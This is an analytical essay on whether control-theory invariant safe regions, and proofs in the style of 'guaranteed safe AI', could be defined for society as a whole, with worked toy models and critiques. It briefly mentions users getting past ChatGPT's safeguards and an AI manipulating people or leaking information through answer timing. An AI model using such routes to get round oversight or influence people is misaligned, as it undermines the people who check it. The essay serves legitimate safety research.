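# Obstacles to defining invariant safe regions for the state of society

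## What an invariant safe region is and what it would prove

An invariant safe region is a set of acceptable states such that, once a system is inside, suitable actions can keep it there for ever. The idea comes from control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and thermostats. Engineers can't simulate an aircraft's entire future, but they can show that every state in the region allows some action that keeps the aircraft in the region a moment later. This covers the entire future, because the same argument applies again at each following moment. Some AI safety researchers would like guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act on the world at large. The most ambitious version would be an invariant safe region for society as a whole, meaning a set of social conditions that are acceptable now and that an AI, or the people directing it, could preserve indefinitely.

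### States, actions and disturbances

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with whatever actions follow, fixes the probabilities of what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will nearly do; yesterday's route adds nothing. An action is anything the controller chooses, such as a turn of the wheel, a dose or a tax rate. A disturbance is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, from weather to an opponent's move. The dynamics are the rule that turns these into the next state:

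x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the present state, u is the action, w is the disturbance, and x' is the state one step later. U is the set of available actions. W is the set of disturbances, and somebody has to specify how large it is.

The safe set, S, contains the states that people judge acceptable now, whether or not anyone can keep the system in S. If "safe" means not having hit anything yet, a car driving at 100 km/h towards a wall five metres away is in S. An invariant region, R, is a part of S that the system never leaves once inside, given suitable actions. This definition has stronger and weaker versions.

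In the plainest version nobody acts and nothing disturbs, and the system stays put of its own accord:

for every x in R, f(x) is in R.

Controlled invariance lets the controller work for the result. From each state in the region, at least one available action leads back into it:

for every x in R there is a u in U such that f(x, u) is in R.

Robust invariance requires in addition that the chosen action succeed against every disturbance within the stated bound:

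for every x in R there is a u in U such that, for every w in W, f(x, u, w) is in R.

The order of the clauses matters because the controller must choose u before w is known, and w can then take the worst value in W. The definition ignores probability, so the controller must be able to keep the state in the region even under a one-in-a-million disturbance if it lies in W. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, call robust regions inherently conservative for this reason. For a society, the greater worry seems to be that whoever wrote down W left out a likely disturbance, which the guarantee would then not cover.

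### The largest region worth having

A safe set may contain many invariant regions, and the largest has a name of its own, which comes from mathematics rather than engineering. In 1976 Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop what he called viability theory, as an attempt to put the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematical form. Chance became the range of futures open to a system at each moment, and necessity became the constraints that it must never break. From the start the theory had social and biological systems in view as well as machines. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of all starting states from which some course of action keeps the system safe for ever:

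Viab(S) = all x₀ in S for which some actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … keep every later state x₁, x₂, x₃, … in S.

The viability kernel is the part of the safe set from which there is always a way to stay safe. From any safe state outside it, no control can prevent the system from leaving the safe set in finite time, a result of Aubin's that *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) restates. The paper's example is a lake that is still clear but won't stay clear even with the largest phosphorus cut the farmers will accept. When safety must also hold despite disturbances or disagreement over which model is right, the paper uses a stricter version, the guaranteed viability kernel.

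Engineers reached much the same objects by their own route and had written a great deal about them by the end of the century. Blanchini's 1999 survey, *Set invariance in control*, cites 178 works. The engineering result that matters most for claims about society, stated in *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, is that a controller can guarantee the constraints for all time, against bounded disturbances, if and only if the state lies inside a robustly invariant region. The "if" is obvious, and the "only if" holds because the set of all states from which some strategy keeps the system safe forever, whatever the disturbances, is itself robustly invariant. When the controller takes the first action of such a strategy from one of these states, the rest of the strategy still works wherever the disturbance puts the system, so the new state is also in the set.

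A worst-case guarantee that a system will stay safe forever, whether the system is a robot or a country, therefore implies that an invariant safe region exists and that the system is in it. This is true whatever method is used to prove the guarantee, and even if no one has tried to define the region.

### An example with one number

The smallest useful example has a single quantity x, which one can think of as a deviation from some target:

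x' = 1.1x + u + w

Without control or disturbance, the deviation x grows by a tenth at every step. The controller can change x by at most 0.3 in either direction, the disturbance can change it by at most 0.1, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 5.

Without control or disturbances, only x = 0 stays where it is, so plain invariance gives a single point. With control but no disturbances, the controller's best action at the upper edge c of a region is to push down with full force, which makes the next state 1.1c − 0.3. This is at most c exactly when c ≤ 3, so the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 3.

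Add the disturbance and the calculation changes by one term. At the edge c, the strongest push down meets the strongest disturbance up, and invariance requires

1.1c − 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ c, which gives 0.1c ≤ 0.2 and so c ≤ 2.

The region |x| ≤ 2 passes the test throughout. Where 1.1x is small enough for the controller to cancel, the next state is the disturbance alone, at most 0.1 in size. Elsewhere the controller pushes back with full force and the next state is at most 2.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2. Nothing larger will do. For any x above 2, the best action against the worst disturbance gives x' = 1.1x − 0.2, which is the same as

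x' − 2 = 1.1(x − 2).

The excess over 2 grows by 10% per step until the state passes 5, and the same happens in the negative direction below −2. The largest robustly invariant region is therefore |x| ≤ 2, so the controller can guarantee safety in only four units of the ten-unit-wide safe set.

Suppose the system starts at x = 4, well inside the safe set. With the best control and the worst disturbance, it moves to 4.2, 4.42, 4.66 and 4.93, then leaves the safe set at the fifth step, when it reaches 5.22. A check that looks four steps ahead finds a safe plan and passes the starting state. Even if the disturbance took its most favourable value, −0.1, at every step, the controller could only just hold the system at 4.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 4.0. If the disturbance were any less favourable at even one step, the state would rise above 4, and it would then eventually leave the safe set whatever the later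 controls and disturbances were. Repeating the four-step check at each step gives a warning at 4.2, where the check fails. By then no action can prevent the system from eventually leaving, and under the worst disturbance only three safe steps remain.

A longer look ahead shrinks the error without removing it. A check over N steps passes every state with

|x| ≤ 2 + 3/1.1ᴺ.

Starting states up to about 4.05 pass a four-step check. The limit falls to 3.16 for ten steps, 2.45 for twenty and 2.03 for fifty. A system that starts at 2.01 can stay safe for 59 steps under the worst disturbance, but it leaves the safe range at the sixtieth. For any finite number of steps, some states just above 2 pass the check and fail later.

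Generating that shrinking sequence is also the standard way to compute an invariant region. One starts with the safe set, removes every state from which the controller cannot guarantee that the next state will be in the remaining set, and repeats. In this example the procedure approaches 2 but never reaches it, though a line of algebra gives the limit. Such a shortcut is seldom available for systems with many variables. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) presents two ways to approximate the largest invariant region for linear systems with bounded disturbances. One approximates it from outside as closely as the user likes but allows a small violation of the constraints, and the other approximates it from inside.

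### From a finite plan to safety without end

Most controllers that plan ahead can only plan a short way. Model predictive control, a widely used method, plans a fixed number of steps, takes the first, observes the new state and plans again. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) explains that the horizon is finite because planning for all future times is intractable. A plan can be safe to its last step and still leave the system in a state from which no safe plan exists, which is the problem the system at x = 4 ran into. A robot in that state has no known action to take.

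Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if a safe plan is found now, another can be found at the next step. The usual way to guarantee it is to require every plan to end inside an invariant region, which serves as the terminal set. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) gives the proof for the case without disturbances, a simple induction.

Suppose the controller has a plan of N actions whose states x₀, x₁, …, x_N all lie in the safe set, with x_N in the invariant region R. It carries out the first action, and the system moves to x₁. The remaining N − 1 actions lead safely from x₁ to x_N. Since R is invariant, some further action leads from x_N to a state in R. Adding this action to the end gives a new plan of N actions that starts from x₁, stays in the safe set and ends in R. The same argument applies at each step, so if a plan exists at the start, one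 exists at every later step. Because the controller only ever carries out the first action of such a plan, the system never leaves the safe set.

The controller can look for a better plan each time, and Benders and colleagues point out that in practice it doesn't use the terminal rule, which gives the action at the end of the plan. The rule is there to show that the search will always find a plan.

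The simplest form of this argument fails under disturbances, because the system no longer arrives exactly at x₁ and the previously planned actions may not suit the state it reaches. The solution is to plan a rule that picks an action for each state that might arise, check that rule against every disturbance in W, and make the terminal set robustly invariant. The same induction then holds, and it is still the standard proof in the field. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control (2025)* uses it for quadrotor drones, *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback (2025)* for nonlinear systems under disturbances, and *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients (2026)* for a method that works from recorded data.

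Fink also shows what happens without the terminal set. He simulates an object whose position and speed are each limited to 10 in size. It starts at position 7.3, moving outwards at full speed, with a controller that plans five steps ahead. The first five rounds of planning succeed, but in the sixth no permitted input keeps the object within its limits, and the program stops with an error. Fink reports that with a suitable terminal set and the same start, the controller brakes at once and finds a plan every time.

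In the one-number system, the requirement is that every plan end in |x| ≤ 2. No plan of any length can guarantee that from x = 4, so the check fails at the outset. The states that pass are exactly those with |x| ≤ 2, whether the horizon is one step or a thousand. The region is useful because a very short check that uses it proves as much as a very long one, while no finite check can prove endless safety without it.

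### Why AI safety wants one

AI developers mostly rely on testing to establish safety, but testing is poorly suited to long time horizons. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's deeper objection is that a test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Conditions change over time, and powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so the paper recommends assuming that such changes will happen.

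Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change the state of the world. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given a justified probability, and this set serves the same purpose as W in robust invariance. The safety specification is a function that gives each pair of AI policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds that score, at best with a proof that others can check. A system qualifies if its score falls within a permitted range.

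This definition doesn't mention invariant regions, and a specification may cover only a limited time. But Dalrymple and colleagues consider deployment with an infinite horizon as one option, the other being a finite deployment period with new verification at its end. If the horizon is infinite, the specification requires that the state never leave the safe set, and the verifier must prove this for every possibility in the world model, then by the equivalence above the verifier has to find an invariant region or something that implies one.

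Under the definition, the world model should also include all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much. It can leave out whatever the specification does not touch, so how much it must cover depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is translating code from C to Rust, for which the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. Other examples are self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis and the screening of synthetic DNA. The last example is a "climate agent" that proposes geoengineering measures which verifiably stabilise the climate without harming the ecosystem. Its world model describes climate dynamics under various interventions. To include every relevant future effect, it would also have to cover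 the economies that emit the gases and the governments that might halt an intervention half-way, which would make it nearly a model of society.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as a sensor. For human behaviour, they suggest listing a whole class of possible conduct and verifying against each member of it, which amounts to treating people as a bounded disturbance. To the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, they answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This does not follow, because a dangerous plan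 needs a model that is accurate only along the path the plan takes, while an invariant region needs one that holds at every state in the region, under every disturbance in the bound, for as long as the guarantee lasts.

The one-number system met that standard because its description specified four things that we would also have to specify for a society. One was the system's state, a single number that anyone could read and that captured everything that mattered for the next step. For a society, somebody must choose which quantities to include, and leaving one out can make two situations look identical on paper when only one of them is recoverable.

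It also had fixed dynamics, with the factor equal to 1.1 at every step. If the factor rises to 1.2, the largest robustly invariant region shrinks from |x| ≤ 2 to |x| ≤ 1. A system at x = 1.5 that was proved safe under the old factor is then outside the region, even though its state hasn't changed.

Its disturbances had a known bound. Doubling that bound from 0.1 to 0.2 also halves the region, and at 0.3, where the disturbance is as strong as the controller, no robustly invariant region remains. Similarly, Benders and colleagues note that proving a robot safe among moving obstacles requires an assumption about the obstacles, for instance that they will avoid the robot or that they stay within known sets. They say the second assumption usually limits the method to structured surroundings with predictable movement or makes its plans overcautious.

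The model also stayed true while the controller used it, because computing a safe region from the factor 1.1 does not change that factor. People, however, do respond to the systems around them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a small example: after a self-driving car has completed a million safe miles, that record may no longer be predictive, because human drivers have grown used to such cars and begun to drive more aggressively around them.

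## Choosing the variables and limits that describe society

Nobody knows which quantities would count as the state of a society. These variables have to be chosen first, because the dynamics, the bound on disturbances and the safe region are all defined in terms of them.

### What makes a list of variables a state

Take any two situations in which every variable on the list has the same value, and suppose that the same actions follow in both. If the list is a state, the probabilities of what happens next are also the same. Writing s for the values on the list and u for the action, the condition is

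P(next s | present s, u, everything earlier) = P(next s | present s, u).

Mathematicians call this the Markov property. A process can have it even when its future is unpredictable. Throws of a fair die are random, for example, and knowing the earlier throws doesn't help predict the next one. A worst-case guarantee needs only a weaker condition, that the two situations have the same set of possible next states. The list must also be enough to determine whether a situation is in the safe set.

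The phrase "the same actions" rules out many lists of variables that forecast well. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate poor visibility with collisions. Such a model may predict accidents accurately without showing how safety would change if visibility got worse. Economic indicators may likewise forecast a country's next year well as long as its government behaves as usual, but fail once an AI recommends something no government has tried.

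A small example shows what one missing variable can do. Let x stand for civil unrest, measured as a deviation from its usual level. An analyst studies past data, finds the familiar rule x' = 1.1x + u + w with the familiar bounds (0.3 for the control, 0.1 for the disturbance), and concludes that the government can keep unrest within |x| ≤ 2 for ever. But the data come from years in which people trusted their institutions. Let T be trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a measure works only as far as people cooperate with it. The true rule is then

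x' = 1.1x + Tu + w.

Suppose two countries both have unrest of x = 1.5, and both governments apply the same maximum effort to reduce it. At the next step, unrest lies between 1.25 and 1.45 in the country where T = 1, and between 1.31 and 1.51 in the country where T = 0.8. Because the same x and the same action lead to different ranges, x alone is not a state.

The safe region also differs between the two countries. A region with edge c is now invariant only if 1.1c − 0.3T + 0.1 ≤ c, so c can be at most 3T − 1. This limit is 2 for the trusting country and 1.4 for the other, which is already outside it at 1.5. Under the worst disturbance, the second country's excess over 1.4 grows by 10% per step. The country stays in the analyst's region for eighteen steps, during which the region looks invariant, then leaves it at the nineteenth and leaves the safe set, |x| ≤ 5, at the thirty-eighth. The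 two countries' ranges of possible next values also overlap between 1.31 and 1.45, so a single observation will often fit either country.

The analyst can repair this by adding T to the list, but then needs a rule for how trust changes. If trust falls toward zero, however slowly, and nothing restores it, it eventually drops below a third and no invariant region is left, so the region found without T was never invariant. Alternatively, the analyst can leave T out and count its effect as a disturbance. If trust never falls below 0.8, low trust can weaken the government's push by at most 0.06. The disturbance bound then rises from 0.1 to 0.16, and the region shrinks to |x| ≤ 1.4, which is valid for both countries. Treating some variables as disturbances also limits the computation, because each variable added to the list makes the region much harder to compute.

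### The lists on offer

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced the planetary boundaries, which are limits for nine processes that they believe keep the Earth system stable, among them climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. Each process is represented by one or two measurable quantities, called control variables. According to *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025), scientists set the limits cautiously, using simulations, possible tipping points, expert judgement and how far each quantity varied during the Holocene, the stable period of roughly the last 12,000 years. Each boundary marks the start of a zone of increasing risk, and most variables have a second line where high risk begins.

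The list describes the planet and leaves out nearly everything else about society, including war, debt, government and trust. The measurements also vary widely in quality. An observatory in Hawaii has recorded carbon dioxide daily since the late 1950s, but scientists must estimate disturbances to fresh water with models. For extinctions, Sakschewski and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 per million species-years, against a limit of 10. For synthetic chemicals, they set the limit at zero released without adequate testing and give no current figure, though they judge that the world has passed the limit. Their ozone figure is an eleven-year mean of data that end in 2022, so it is centred on 2017, eight years before the report came out. The number of variables is also unclear. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), the interactive companion to the latest assessment, has 14 readings,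 while Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* gives 13.

Some of the limits are less definite than they look on a chart. Sakschewski and colleagues concede that the ozone boundary has "no clear threshold", and they set it provisionally at 5% below the average for 1964 to 1980. In the same report, they counted the ocean acidification boundary as crossed for the first time. They track acidification by the saturation of surface seawater with aragonite, a mineral that corals and many shellfish build with, and lower saturation is worse. They had tightened the limit to 2.86, and the measured value was 2.84. The ocean is acidifying, but with a gap of only 0.02, whether the boundary counts as crossed depends heavily on where the limit is set. Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist argued in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012) that six of the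 nine processes have no global threshold at all.

In 2012 Kate Raworth, then an economist at Oxfam, drew a ring of social minimums, such as food, health, schooling, income and political voice, inside the ring of planetary limits. The space between the two rings gave the "doughnut" its name. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, call the combination the safe and just operating space. This safe set is much closer to what people mean by an acceptable society, but its variables don't fully describe society's state. They record who lacks what and leave out much that determines what happens next, such as military strength, public debt and technology. The data also arrive late. The revised doughnut that Fanning and Raworth published in 2025 uses series that stop in 2022. The social minimums are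 also political choices. The income floor relies on an international poverty line, and Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued in 2020 that the World Bank's version was far too low.

National accounts are the most timely of the four lists. International bodies led by the UN write the rules, and national statistical offices compile the figures. The first US estimates appear within about a month of the end of each quarter. The accounts leave out most unpaid work at home, and the headline total, gross domestic product, does not show who receives the income. Early estimates can be badly wrong when accuracy matters most. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that the American economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but by July 2011 it had revised the figure to 8.9%. The accounts contain no limits either, so anyone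 defining a safe set must take them from elsewhere. The best-known candidates are the European Union's ceilings of 3% of GDP for government deficits and 60% for public debt. *Redesigning EU Fiscal Rules* (Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer, 2021) proposes replacing such numbers with case-by-case judgement.

Indices of state fragility come closest to measuring the trust variable in the example. The Fund for Peace, an American non-profit organisation, publishes the Fragile States Index every year. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on twelve indicators, including the legitimacy of the state and divisions within its elite, and adds up the scores. Two countries with a total of 70 can have different problems and different futures, so the total fails the state test even if the twelve scores together would pass it. The 2010 edition placed both Tunisia and Libya outside the hundred most fragile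 countries, and by the end of 2011 both governments had fallen. A state would have to give the probability of revolutions, which the index was never meant to forecast. The Fund sets the thresholds between its categories itself, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles a different list of fragile states by a different method.

Nobody designed any of these lists as a set of state variables for society. Merging them would reduce the omissions, but the merged list would be only as current as the variable that is updated most slowly.

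### When the present is outside the safe set

In September, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published the latest assessment, the Planetary Health Check (2026), which lists seven of the nine planetary boundaries as crossed. The exceptions are ozone and aerosols (fine airborne particles). According to Down To Earth, four of the seven (climate, the biosphere, nutrient flows and synthetic substances) are in the high-risk zone. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that all seven are further past their limits than ever recorded.

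An invariant region lies inside the safe set. If the planetary boundaries define that set, the world is outside both and would have to enter the region before it could be kept there. Relaxing every limit to its high-risk line wouldn't change this, because four boundaries would still be crossed. A looser definition of safety, such as "civilisation survives", would include the present state. That choice is legitimate, but it gives a much weaker guarantee, and anyone who makes it should say so.

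Otherwise the task becomes return. Viability theory has a concept for this, the capture basin, which Kittel and colleagues use alongside the viability kernel. For a target set Z it is

Capt(Z) = all x₀ from which some actions bring the state into Z in finite time.

Recovery should aim for the viability kernel rather than the whole safe set, because a system that re-enters the safe set outside the kernel will leave it again. Kittel and colleagues call a state an abyss if the system can return from it to acceptable conditions only a limited number of times, and a trench if it never can. The one-number system has trenches, such as x = 6, just outside the safe set. Even with the strongest corrective push and no disturbance, the deviation grows from 6 to 6.6 − 0.3 = 6.3 and keeps growing.

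Returning to the safe region also requires a second set of limits. The route back passes through conditions outside the first set, so someone has to specify what must not happen even during the return. The definition by Kittel and colleagues can require the path to stay inside a further set of states until it reaches the target.

Scientists have imperfect knowledge of the dynamics that determine whether the present state is in a capture basin. The ozone layer is an encouraging case. Its long decline gave way to a recovery in the mid-1990s, after a treaty called the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals destroying it, although Sakschewski and colleagues think the recovery may have levelled off. The land is a less encouraging case. Forests and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but We Don't Have Time reports that the scientists behind the 2026 assessment ask whether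 current models overestimate how long this will continue. If they do, the same models would make a return to the safe region look easier than it is.

### How much rich social data leaves unexplained

All these lists describe whole countries or the whole planet with a few dozen numbers, and adding more detail may not fix their omissions. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports poor results from the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known test of how far detail helps.

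The organisers used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. For 4,242 families, they had 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and "grit", whether the family suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Participants built their models using the true outcomes for half the families. Their predictions were then scored on families whose outcomes only the organisers had seen. 160 teams submitted predictions, and many used modern machine learning.

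The score was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple regression on four variables an expert had chosen.

The 12,942 variables in the Challenge could still form a state, even though they predicted outcomes poorly. A state has to determine only the probabilities of outcomes, so the list could be a perfect state with an R² of 0.05 if the remaining variation were pure chance. The Challenge can't show whether that variation comes from chance, missing variables, or relationships that a few thousand families were too few to reveal. The source hardly matters for a worst-case guarantee about a particular family, because the disturbance set has to include whatever variation the variables leave unexplained,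 which here is nearly all of it.

The Challenge did not test predictions of aggregates, such as the average over many families. If prediction errors are independent from family to family, they largely cancel, and the average error over 4,242 families is about 65 times smaller than the typical error for one. An insurer can therefore be confident about next year's total claims while knowing almost nothing about any one customer. But errors that people share do not cancel. With a correlation of only 0.05 between any two families' errors, the error of the average never falls below about 22% of the individual error, even for a population of millions. Recessions, epidemics and panics cause shared errors, and they are the shocks that a safe region for society would most need to withstand. The Challenge also involved no interventions, so it gives little idea of how the families would have responded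 to a policy.

### Whether a rough model can still be sound

An incomplete model can still support a guarantee. Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model need only be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. It does not have to be complete, which would mean implying everything that is true. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 without giving its exact value.

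Suppose that for each state x and action u, the model gives a set F(x, u) of possible next states that always contains the real next state. If for every x in R there is an action u that keeps all of F(x, u) inside R, then that action also keeps the real system inside R, however crude the model is. The analyst who widened the disturbance bound to 0.16 without measuring trust used this argument, and the result held for both countries.

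Ammann's more ambitious example is a virus. Predicting how ill it will make someone is hopeless, but to show that it can't infect people at all, she argues, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it relies on a sound over-approximation, a model that allows for everything that can happen and for some things that can't.

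For a society, it is hard to find an F that is both sound and small enough to be useful. An F that allows people to do anything is sound, but it leaves no safe region invariant. In the unrest example, a much smaller F has the same effect. If trust could fall to 0.3, a full push would achieve only 0.09, less than the disturbance of 0.1, so the government could not guarantee staying within any safe region.

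Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, doubts that anyone can find such a model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objected that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches a partly unknown reality. He was discussing biology, and noted that scientists can't yet account for much of the genetic material found in people. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

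Ammann suggested accepting an AI's answer only with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer would be. The AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining. One reader proposed turning this into a limit by assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than N bits, and forbidding them to use the AI more than N times. The reader admitted that nobody knows N, that an AI could leak information through how long it takes to answer, and that drugs and disease also change minds.

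I think this attempt fails even on its own terms, because it assumes the claim about human psychology that it needs to prove, which is that short messages are harmless. One bit is enough to tell a depositor whether to withdraw savings from a bank. An AI that sets taxes or allocates credit also changes what people do without sending them any message.

Sound bounds on behaviour exist where something physical limits what people can do. A district can't draw more electricity than its cables will carry, and an engineer can use that limit without modelling what residents think. Opinion, trust and the willingness to fight have no comparable physical limit. Ammann herself considers the approach less suitable where individual people affect outcomes in ways that don't average out across a large population, which would confine it to areas such as power grids and supply chains.

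Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs that a drone can't crash or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox would be worth a great deal of money, so some would already exist if they were remotely practical. In the comments on Ammann's post, one defender of the approach conceded that compelling demonstrations were still missing, but said that the position paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that paper, replied to Hatfield-Dodds that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI will find whatever weaknesses it has. He may be right, but the need for a proof is no evidence that one is possible. Ammann's reply answers the objection that models of society are incomplete, but it doesn't show that anyone can bound collective behaviour tightly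 enough to leave a safe region. Nobody seems to have done so yet.

### Checks for an assessor

Someone who has to judge a claimed safe region can test the list of variables by checking whether past values, or a plausible variable left off the list, improve the prediction of what comes next once the present values and the action are known. If either does, the list isn't a state. In the unrest example, with disturbances spread evenly over their range, a standard statistical test would need about fifteen observations from each country to have a good chance of telling the countries apart, which means about fifteen years if each step is a year. The test will miss an omitted variable that never changed in the data, however much it matters, as it would have missed trust in the analyst's records. The assessor should therefore look for other countries or earlier decades in which that variable did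 change.

Measurement lag requires a safety margin. Suppose the unrest figure takes three steps to compile and the government does nothing in the meantime. Even with full trust, unrest could by then have grown from 1.25 to 2, so only a reading of 1.25 or less shows that the country is still inside the region. Comparing a three-year-old figure directly with the edge of the region omits this margin. Revisions need a separate margin, which the assessor can estimate by comparing first estimates with final ones, especially for crisis years.

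The assessor should also find out who set the limits, and when. A developer who wants approval for an AI benefits from a safe set wide enough to include the present. Repeating the calculation with other limits shows how much the result depends on them. In the one-number system, raising the limit from 5 to 10 changes nothing, because the dynamics alone confine the region to 2, but lowering it to 1 puts a country at 1.5 outside. For ocean acidification, the measured value of 2.84 would have counted as safe under the earlier limit of about 2.75.

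## Writing down dynamics that do not stay fixed

Even a complete list of variables needs a rule for how they change, and in a society that rule may itself change. In the unrest example with full trust, the growth factor might rise from 1.1 to 1.2 because news of each riot now travels faster. The edge of the largest robustly invariant region is at 0.2/(factor − 1), so it moves from 2 to 1. This halves the region, as in the one-number system, and a country with unrest of 1.5 is now outside it. Under the worst disturbance, its unrest climbs to 1.6, then 1.72, and leaves the safe set at the twelfth step, despite the government's full effort. With no disturbance, that effort would only just hold unrest at 1.5.

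Whether the analyst could have prepared for this depends on what she knew beforehand. The factor may drift within known limits or jump between known regimes, or something may enter that her model has no term for.

### Drift within known limits

If the factor always lies between 1.1 and 1.2, the analyst can treat it as one more disturbance and look for a region that works at every value in that range. That region is |x| ≤ 1, half the size of the region for a factor fixed at 1.1. The smaller region applies even in years when the factor stays at 1.1.

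Knowing how fast the factor can change wins some of this back, because the region can then vary with time. Writing R_t for the region at step t and f_t for the dynamics at that step, the requirement is

for every x in R_t there is a u in U such that, for every w in W, f_t(x, u, w) is in R_{t+1}.

Each region lies in the safe set and has to lead only into the next one. Suppose the factor starts at 1.1 and can rise by at most 0.01 per step until it reaches 1.2. The fastest rise is the worst case, and it ends at the tenth step, from which point the edge must be 1. Earlier edges follow by working backwards. If a_t is the factor at step t and c_t the edge, then

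c_t = (c_{t+1} + 0.2)/a_t.

This puts the region's edge at 1.11 at the fifth step and 1.36 at the start. A country can therefore start at 1.36 instead of 1, provided it reduces unrest as the region shrinks. The country at 1.5 is still outside the region.

The calculation needs a final limit on the factor to work back from. If the factor can keep rising, the region keeps shrinking, and no region remains once the factor passes 3.

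### Switches between known regimes

A regime is a rule that holds for a while before another replaces it, as when an economy moves from peace to war. If the factor can jump from 1.1 to 1.2 at any moment, only |x| ≤ 1 is safe. With N steps' warning of the jump, the safe region widens to |x| ≤ 2 − 1/1.1ᴺ, so the country at 1.5 needs at least eight. It can then reach 0.93 before the jump by pushing at full force, even under the worst disturbance.

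A region that holds for all regimes has to satisfy a stricter condition than one region for each:

for every x in R there is a u in U such that, for every regime i and every w in W, f_i(x, u, w) is in R.

The government must choose u without knowing which regime applies. Suppose a curfew reduces unrest in one regime and increases it by the same amount in the other, so that the second rule is x' = 1.1x − u + w. Each regime alone has the safe region |x| ≤ 2. A government that can't tell them apart has no safe region, because any intervention may increase unrest and doing nothing lets it grow. If the government could see the regime before acting, the safe region would still be |x| ≤ 2, however often the regimes alternate.

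How much difficulty regime changes cause depends heavily on how soon anyone can recognise them, and recognition is often slow. For example, the committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

### Mechanisms missing from the model

Past data alone cannot bound the effect of a mechanism that has not yet operated. For the rule that best fits any historical record, we can write a second rule that agrees with it at every step in the record but differs afterwards, or differs only in conditions that no country has yet experienced. Both rules fit the record equally well, however large the difference is elsewhere. An analyst may have good grounds for dismissing the second rule, such as its arbitrariness or a theory of what causes unrest, but those grounds do not come from the record.

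If we assume that the future resembles the past, we can bound a risk, but often only weakly. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years from 1946 to 2025. If the chance of use is the same every year and independent of other years, that record rules out, at the 95% confidence level, only annual chances above about 3.7%. At 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one use in the next 25 years is about 61%. A new weapon or command system could also change the annual chance, and the bound would then no longer hold.

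The explicit world model that Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to testing has the same weakness wherever its dynamics come from fitting past data.

### How well people forecast social change

How much this matters in practice depends on how often social dynamics change enough to make forecasts inaccurate. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments on this question. Teams of researchers received more than three years of monthly American data on twelve series, covering life satisfaction, emotion on social media, party support, political polarisation, and attitudes on race and gender. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the last six of those months.

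The organisers compared the forecasts with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the researchers beat all three on only one of the twelve series, people's stated views about women and careers, and did no better than 802 members of the public on eight. In the second, they beat all three methods on five series, all measures of racial or gender bias. Gender attitudes and positive emotion were among the easier things to forecast, while party support and negative emotion were among the hardest.

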